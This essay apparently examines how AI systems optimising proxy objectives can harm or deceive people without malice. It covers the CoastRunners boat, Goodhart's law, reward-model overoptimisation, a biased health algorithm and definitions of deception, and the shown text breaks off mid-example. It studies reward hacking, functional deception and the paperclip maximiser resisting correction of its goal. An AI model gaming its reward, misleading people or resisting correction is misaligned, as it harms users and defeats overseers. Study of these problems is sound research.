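# Whether AI systems without malice can deceive or harm people by optimising a proxy

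## Optimisers, proxies, intent and malevolence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do damage while doing well at the task their makers set. The makers usually cannot specify everything they want, so they give the system a measurable score as a proxy. When the score doesn't match what they want, the system can hurt people in the process of raising it, and can mislead people if their false beliefs help raise it. This can happen even if the system feels nothing and nobody wishes anyone harm. Writers on AI have warned of such harm since 1960, at first with fables and thought experiments and later with cases from working software.

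An optimiser is a system or process that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. A route planner that compares journey times is an optimiser. So is natural selection, which has no mind and keeps the variants that leave the most offspring. Most AI follows the same pattern, in which people define an objective and the machine searches for ways to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model of the field in *If We Succeed* (2022).

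A system's proxy objective is the score that people train or tell it to raise. The true objective is what the people concerned want, which the proxy measures imperfectly. For example, a school's true objective might be to educate children, and its proxy the exam pass rate. Once teachers work to raise the pass rate, it tracks education less well than before. This tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target under optimisation is called Goodhart's law.

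### The boat that never finished

The best-known small example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing, so OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for learning software.

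The software learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. The reward is just a number that arrives as the program acts. The program learns a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and training pushes that policy towards the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In CoastRunners the r's were game points, so no term in the sum stood for the finishing line.

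The trained agent (a program that perceives and acts) found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than any boat could have scored by completing the course normally. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. The word "hacking" is a little misleading, since the agent broke no rule of the game and tampered with nothing.

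The boat did not learn badly either, since going in circles was the best policy available under its reward. Google DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus assigns a value to each position and rewards only the change in value, so (leaving the discount aside) a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall. The CoastRunners targets gave reward again on every lap, so a more capable learner would only have circled more efficiently.

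Clark and Amodei suggested several repairs. The program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom head for the finish, or it could carry over a common-sense reward from many similar games. They also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that last idea by having people rate what a system does and training the system on a reward learned from those ratings. A person watching the boat circle the lagoon would have rated it poorly, so human ratings are a better proxy than game points, but they are still a proxy because people can approve of things that aren't good for them. Clark and Amodei expected problems with their own repairs. They wrote that a program that had met only small penalties for leaving the road in racing games might treat leaving the road as a small matter where the stakes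 were higher.

"Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" acknowledges that easily measured proxies often work well. Its boat race example shows that optimising a proxy can go wrong and how, but not how often. The only damage was to boats in a video game.

### Feeling, having a goal, intending and wishing harm

Saying that the boat cheated, or that it did not care whom it hit, conflates four things that people distinguish in ordinary life.

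Sentience is the capacity to feel. Someone half asleep in the sun can feel the warmth without trying to achieve anything, so feeling doesn't require a goal. A system can also have a goal without feeling, at least in the thin sense of "goal" that engineers use. Russell defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and his examples include corporations, nations and thermostats. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold.

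Having a goal is also different from intending every effect of pursuing it. A commuter who starts the car at six wakes the baby next door. The commuter may even know about the baby, but waking it is not part of the plan, and the commuter would still drive to work if the baby slept through. A rough test of whether someone intends an effect is whether their plan would still work without it.

A person can intend an effect, even an unpleasant one, without wishing harm. To wish harm is to want it even when it serves no further purpose. A dentist intends to drill because the filling requires it, but would gladly skip the drilling if the tooth could heal some other way. A friend who claims to be busy on Saturday to keep a surprise party secret intends to create a false belief, but only out of kindness.

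By these tests, the boat had a goal only in the sense that a thermostat has one, as far as anyone could show. The collisions earned it no points, and circling in the lagoon would have scored just as well without the other boats. An engineer can find out whether an effect contributes to a system's score without settling whether software can intend anything, which philosophers dispute.

### From accident to malevolence

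Decisions that cause harm differ considerably in how the harm factored into them. A factory on a river can illustrate five cases.

| Step | What defines it | The factory |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody had reason to expect the harm | A well-maintained pipe bursts and kills the fish |
| Indifference | The harm has no weight in the choice, which neither seeks nor avoids it | The costings have no line for fish, so the cheapest process wins |
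| Recklessness | The task goes on despite signs that it may cause harm | Dead fish collect at the outfall and the manager keeps the plant running |
| Deception as a means | False beliefs help to reach the goal | The manager sends inspectors clean samples to keep the licence |
| Malevolence | Harm to others is an end in itself | The manager poisons the river so that the villagers downstream will suffer |

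The scale does not measure damage, since a burst pipe may kill more fish than a poisoner and a lie may do no damage. The manager in the table can plan and lie, but many AI systems cannot do either in the full sense. For software, the fourth step therefore means functional deception, which is causing false beliefs because doing so raises the score, whatever the system intends or feels.

"Malevolence" has a narrower meaning here than "malicious" has in much writing about AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes of disaster into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones. Its intentional cause is malicious use, which covers anyone who deliberately uses AI to do widespread harm, including people who spread propaganda or run mass surveillance. Many such people want power or money and would take it without the harm if they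 could, so on the scale above they are ruthless but not malevolent. The paper puts "proxy gaming", its name for optimising a flawed objective to an extreme degree, under the internal causes, and proxy gaming doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions.

They add that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. In their example, a research team excited about speeding up medicine openly releases an AI system with biological skills that somebody else could use to make weapons. A step on the scale therefore describes one party, and two parties to the same event can be on different steps. In the boat race, the agent was indifferent to the collisions, while for its makers the episode was an accident.

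Another case from the same overview shows that an AI system can pursue a harmful target without wishing to harm anyone. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. The program still ranked molecules by a score, but the researchers had reversed how toxicity affected that score.

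### The idea since 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made this argument when there was little software it could apply to. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, draughts programs of the time could already beat the people who had programmed them. A machine that learns may therefore act on strategies its makers did not foresee. It may also act so fast that they understand what it is doing only when it has finished.

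Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His military example is closer to the boat race. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that secures a "nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot step in once a machine has started must first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. On this account, the danger requires both a wrong purpose and a machine that acts too quickly or irreversibly for people to correct it, so the factory owner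 could have avoided bankruptcy by checking the warehouse regularly.

Wiener cited tales of magic that carries out requests literally to show how old the worry was. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a broom fetches water until the boy who enchanted it nearly drowns. Wiener also cited the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to destroy the fisherman who releases him. That tale fits the argument badly, and the broom is a better model, because the genie acts from ordinary ill will.

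Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom warned against thinking of such a system as a very clever person, because its motives could be quite unlike human ones. It might have no wish to rebel, or it might have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A "well-meaning team of programmers" could give it such a goal by mistake, and it would then convert first the Earth and later parts of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped valuing them. This resistance would be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to achieve another.

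Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, made the much-repeated remark that an AI need neither hate nor love people to destroy them, since their bodies are made of atoms that have other uses. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), closes with a similar view of the natural world: "Nature is not cruel, but indifferent", and the indifference can be hard to tell from hostility. A tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis had a disease that nobody at the time could cure, though no one had inflicted it out of spite.

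The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) responded to a later version of the remark in a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky, and readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". In that version, a paperclip maximiser that leaves a person alive makes fewer paperclips, because it could have made more from the same atoms. This goes further than Wiener's factory, which did its damage by running too long. If an objective has no upper limit, anything it gives no weight to is raw material, so a system that is indifferent to people will no longer leave them alone. This conclusion holds only for a system with such an objective and enough power to act on it.

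Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained the myth of King Midas in terms of optimisation. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then he could not eat. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care very much about one of those others. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, gives a similar example in which a household robot is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat without taking its sentimental value into account.

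By 2022 Russell was explicitly arguing that machines could take control without developing consciousness or objectives of their own, because the fixed objectives that might lead them to do so would be ones people had given them. In his view, a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely would be enough to "assure catastrophe". "Assure" is a strong word for an argument that rests on how objectives work in general. The boat race is evidence for the mechanism, but not for harm on that scale.

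Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, claims that the harm is already happening at scale. It cites a stock-market crash set off by trading algorithms and a video site's promotion of divisive content, and it calls the danger "obedience". It gives little evidence for these cases, and one item on its list of present harms, the misuse of autonomous weapons, fits poorly because misuse implies a person with a purpose. "Obedience" is also not quite the right word, since Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would pursue the score its makers gave it but fight them if they tried to correct the mistake.

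Writers from Wiener to Russell show that harm without malice is a coherent idea, and the boat is a small, real case of it. Three questions remain. Can systems that merely raise a score deceive people? Can they do serious or even catastrophic harm? And must an analysis of AI safety assume malevolence, or are the lower steps of the scale reason enough for concern?

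## How optimising a proxy damages what it leaves out

The CoastRunners boat only failed to finish a race, but a proxy can do more damage when the things people value compete for the same limited money, time, space or attention. Raising one then takes from the others. An optimiser whose score counts only some of them will keep making that trade long after it has stopped being worthwhile, because its score leaves out the losses.

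### Two goods and one budget

Suppose a person has ten units of a resource to divide between two goods, x and y. The true value of the result is ln x + ln y, but the proxy counts only x. The natural logarithm, ln, represents diminishing returns, since going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much value as going from 4 to 8. It also falls without limit as the amount nears zero, which suits goods that nobody can do without, such as food and water.

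| x | y | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises total value. A small increase in x adds 1/x per unit, and the matching decrease in y removes 1/y per unit, so the trade is a net gain as long as x is smaller than y. Past (5, 5), it is a net loss. At (9.9, 0.1), each further small increase in x removes about a hundred times as much value as it adds, yet the proxy still goes up. An optimiser that stopped at x = 9 would have lost about a third of the best possible value. The loss becomes unlimited only in the last one per cent of the proxy score.

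Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a physical constraint limits how much of everything can exist at once. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

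If a machine optimising a proxy settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable.

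A second theorem gives the two conditions under which true utility (the paper's term for true value) ends up below any given level. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, true utility falls this far whichever attributes the designer included and however the machine searches. The logarithm example meets both if each good is measured by its logarithm, which has no lowest value. If a law guaranteed the person one unit of y, the second condition would fail and true value would fall no lower than 2.20.

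Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender, software that chooses which posts or videos to show. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is the hardest of the four. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point, and it ends below that point whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose. These results come from a formula, not from a real platform.

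The theorem assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, but some goods that the proxy omits do not. For example, a haulage firm that minimises its fuel bill also cuts its exhaust fumes, even if it doesn't measure them. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the proxy and that optimisation never stops.

A proxy can also fail because of what it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is a step towards what people want. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a very long time elsewhere, which lowers its average score. The policy with the best average therefore stays at the instrumental goal permanently. The boat's targets worked in much the same way.

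### Noise, unfamiliar ground and tampering

Competition for resources is one of several things that can separate a proxy from its target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. His remark covers several kinds of failure, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts by mechanism.

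The mildest is selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest players will usually not be the best ones. Suppose that a proxy equals the true value plus an independent random error. The top scorers then tend to have both high value and lucky errors. When both quantities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve),

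expected gain in true value = gain in proxy × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Selecting harder still helps, but by less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart, which is more dangerous, occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which people had checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings predict storm damage well only up to that limit. *Embedded Agency* calls this form especially scary because an optimiser's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. The boat race is another example, since points correlate with progress round the course only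 among players who are trying to finish.

An optimiser may also act on the measure itself, or on whatever connects the measure to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by altering them, without improving learning. This is causal Goodhart, and it can happen even if the marks tracked learning perfectly until the teacher changed them. A less obvious case is a planner who builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.

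Finally, other people can exploit a measure for their own ends, which is adversarial Goodhart. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. (The story may not be true.)

Which fix might work depends on how optimising the proxy causes damage. Someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount high scores accordingly, but that won't stop a teacher with access to the mark book from changing the marks.

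### Why hardly any proxy is safe under unlimited pressure

A proxy would have to be extraordinarily good to be safe however hard a machine optimised it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. Let P(π) be the expected proxy score of a policy π, and T(π) its expected true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

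P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

and unhackable if no such pair exists.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value more. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room.

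The proxy is no longer safe to optimise if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else. It scores 1 on the proxy and has a true reward of 1. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. This policy is better, with a true reward of 1.9, but it scores lower on the proxy, at 0.9.

The same thing happens in general because expected reward is a weighted sum. It multiplies how often a policy takes each action in each situation by the reward for doing so, then adds the results. If two reward functions weight the actions in genuinely different ways, some small shift in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. A machine that can choose any policy, including random ones, can always make that shift. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every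 policy as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Considering only policies that already score well does not avoid the problem, because small shifts are possible among those too.

Useful unhackable proxies exist when a machine chooses from a finite list of policies, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to correct an earlier statement of the result.

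The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A single disagreement with the true objective makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever reach the policies concerned. For example, a reward for washing dishes would count as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test that is closer to what most people would call damage. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the policy people started with.

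### The rise and fall of the true score

Theorems show what could happen, but experiments are needed to find out what does happen in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran such experiments on language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

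They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For each method they recorded the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed

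best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Under reinforcement learning the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

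Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more gently. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early. Contrary to expectation, a more capable language model did not exploit the proxy any faster in this small comparison. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

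Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to noise, and β mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the curves don't measure any gap between the answers people choose and what is good for them.

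Later experiments have found the same pattern elsewhere, though the true reward does not always fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a proxy based on surface features of the text rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed flat. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, so the optimisation neither helped nor harmed by the true measure.

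### Is strong divergence the default?

Whether the true score keeps rising, levels off or collapses depends heavily on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. Statisticians describe this by the tails of the error's distribution. Height has light tails, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has heavy tails, since a few people have many thousands of times the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases in which the proxy is the true value plus an error. When the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the true value, and the correlation between proxy and true value fades extremely slowly. When the true value is bounded and the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the true value rises and then drops sharply. Nearly all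 the very highest scores then come from huge errors, so picking the highest score becomes little better than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, similarly found that with heavy-tailed error, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the original model and doing no more good than the original did.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to make a much stronger claim. They argue that some error is inevitable in general-purpose AI, because developers cannot specify everything they want and training does not perfectly achieve even what they specify. This error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy does not constrain. A good outcome requires the error to have lighter tails than the true value, so they call a strong Goodhart regime, in which more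 optimisation makes things worse, "a plausible default". They add that nobody can tell in advance at what point this will start, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

The first half of this argument is sound, but inevitable error is weak support for the claim that strong divergence is the default. Not knowing the shape of the error's tail is no evidence that the tail is heavy. The cases where the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value also support less than Maier and colleagues suggest when they describe behaviour "progressively opposed to what was intended". In those cases, extreme optimisation returns the true value to its level without optimisation, but not below it. To get an unlimited loss, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to construct a case in which the error depends on the true value and has its heaviest tail where the true value is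 worst.

The available measurements are mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous and the tail of a score is only indirect evidence about the tail of its error. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others that tested hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. That is a substantial share, but the researchers chose those proxies in order to study hacking, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary ones fail. Gold scores fell after their peak in Gao's experiments but did not change in the legal study.

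A better argument for the claim doesn't rely on the tails of random noise. Guarantees for light-tailed error usually assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. The logarithm example has no noise, and the gap between proxy and true value is widest where y is running out, because the proxy leaves out that shortage. So where omitted goods compete with measured ones, the error depends on the true value and grows as the proxy is optimised, and we should expect unlimited optimisation to cause strong divergence.

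Dependence between the true value and the proxy's error isn't always so harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that when both are normally distributed and the true value varies more, optimising the proxy keeps raising the true value even if the two are correlated. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true values and optimisation drives the true value to its minimum.

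In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 versions of a simple recommender with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the best true score among all the versions was 56,539. They do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it is a good reason not to rely on correlation alone to judge safety.

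It is reasonable to expect some divergence between a proxy and the true value under heavy optimisation. A reversal, in which more optimisation reduces the true value, requires further conditions that hold only in some systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that Goodhart mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always reduces the true value.

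### When a proxy stays safe

The simplest protection is to stop optimising early. How early depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. For heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule. If the proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent of options may already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their formula for normally distributed error allows far more selection, with a correlation of 0.99 keeping the proxy informative down to roughly the best option in 50 billion.

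More data allows more optimisation, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Raising K beyond about log M risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the safe amount of optimisation and raises the possible gain by only about 40 per cent. The formula fits their data closely. It partly answers the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, but only partly, because their experiments had a gold model to measure against and developers serving real people do not.

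Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the original model can raise the true value indefinitely. A developer can't choose the error directly, but can cap the reward so that no single unusual answer earns an enormous score. The cap removes the heavy-tail problem but doesn't protect goods that the reward omits.

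One remedy for omitted goods is to keep revising the proxy. In the logarithm example, suppose the person starts at (2, 8) and tells the machine to raise x. This helps until the two amounts are equal, so if the person checks again and stops the machine then, it has done only good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this, in which the person builds the proxy from the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource and replaces it before the machine has changed the world much. Their result holds only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not hinder them from changing its objective. Wiener's bottle factory fails the second condition because it produces bottles faster than the owner reacts. Another remedy is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, but nobody knows how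 to do that reliably when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown.

Fresh feedback also helps with learned rewards. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation adds βd log k to the final gold score, but does not correct for simple noise. They assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same from round to round. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback never leads to a policy worse than the reference policy. All of these methods need someone who can recognise a bad result, and human ratings are themselves an imperfect proxy.

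### A health algorithm that ranked patients by cost

The best-measured case of harm from a proxy involves a statistical program that only made predictions and was incapable of malice. Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give extra nursing and closer attention to patients with complex needs, and many use a commercial risk score to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such scores are applied to about 200 million people a year. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

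The true objective was to find the patients who most needed help, and the proxy was cost. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. Cost is a natural choice because sick people generally cost more and insurers already have the figures. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with the same score, Black patients consistently had more active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

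The algorithm predicted costs well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. Their lower spending therefore made them look healthier than they were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

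The gap between cost and need existed from the start, and predicting cost more accurately would not have closed it. This differs from the over-optimisation in Gao's curves, where a proxy works until a system optimises it too far. The study measured who missed out on extra help, but not how many people's health suffered as a result.

When the researchers trained a new model on the same hospital's data to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the top 3 per cent rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

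## Whether deception needs an intention

The American health algorithm gave hospitals a false picture of which patients were sickest, but few people would say it deceived them. It would have given patients the same scores whether or not anyone believed them. A swindler, by contrast, forges accounts so that somebody will believe them. Functional deception, in which a system causes false beliefs because doing so raises its score, falls between these two cases, and people who study deception disagree about whether to call it that.

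Many philosophers hold that deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead, so a system without intentions cannot do it. Some AI researchers keep the intention but define it by what a system's choices depend on, which lets a machine have one. Many biologists, and other AI researchers, drop intention and ask whether a misleading signal persists because it pays. Four cases show where these views part:

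- A broken thermometer shows 20 degrees in a freezing room, and someone believes it.
- A female *Photuris* firefly copies the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eats the males that come to it.
- A chatbot backs up a claim by citing an article that does not exist.
- A man selling a car tells the buyer that it has never been in a crash, knowing that it has.

### Deceiving on purpose

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. People can do this without speaking, as in Mahon's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. They can also do it by saying something true. In another of his examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend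 Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had glandular fever for a fortnight, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. An AI system could mislead its users in the same way, so checking whether each of its statements is true would not catch every case.

The argument for requiring an intention is that "deception" covers far too much without one. If deceiving meant only causing a false belief, a white wall under a red lamp would deceive anyone who thought it was red. So would a woman who mentions a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who thinks she means C. S. Lewis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on the study of AI models' inner workings, lists jokes, metaphors, fiction, role play and plain error as ways of saying something false without lying. Chatbots produce all of these every day. On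 the traditional view, they differ from fraud in what the speaker intends.

On this view, as expected, the thermometer does not deceive, and the car seller does if the buyer believes him. The firefly deceives only if insects have intentions. Whether the chatbot deceives depends on whether software can intend anything, which philosophers dispute. Some AI researchers still require intention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models, adapts a psychologist's definition of human deception and keeps the words "deliberate attempt".

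Not all philosophers accept the traditional definition of deception, which requires an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who wrote "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), among those who think that deception can be unintentional. Their definition covers anyone who causes or allows another person to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one. By that standard, a landlord who hangs up a thermometer without knowing it is faulty deceives every tenant who reads it. Most later writers would say that the landlord misled the tenants, because they reserve "deceived" for something done on purpose.

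### Intention as what a choice depends on

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep the traditional definition but rebuild its parts from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of who decides what, what each party can observe and how the payoffs follow, with probabilities attached. Within it they define three terms:

- **Belief:** an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false.
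- **Intention:** an agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision. Had the effect already been achieved, it would have decided differently.
- **Deception:** a signaller deceives a target about a claim if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the claim, the claim is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

Their main example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender either holds its ground or retreats, and an attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The defender gains 2 points if it isn't attacked, and another 1 point for holding if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker gains 1 point for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one.

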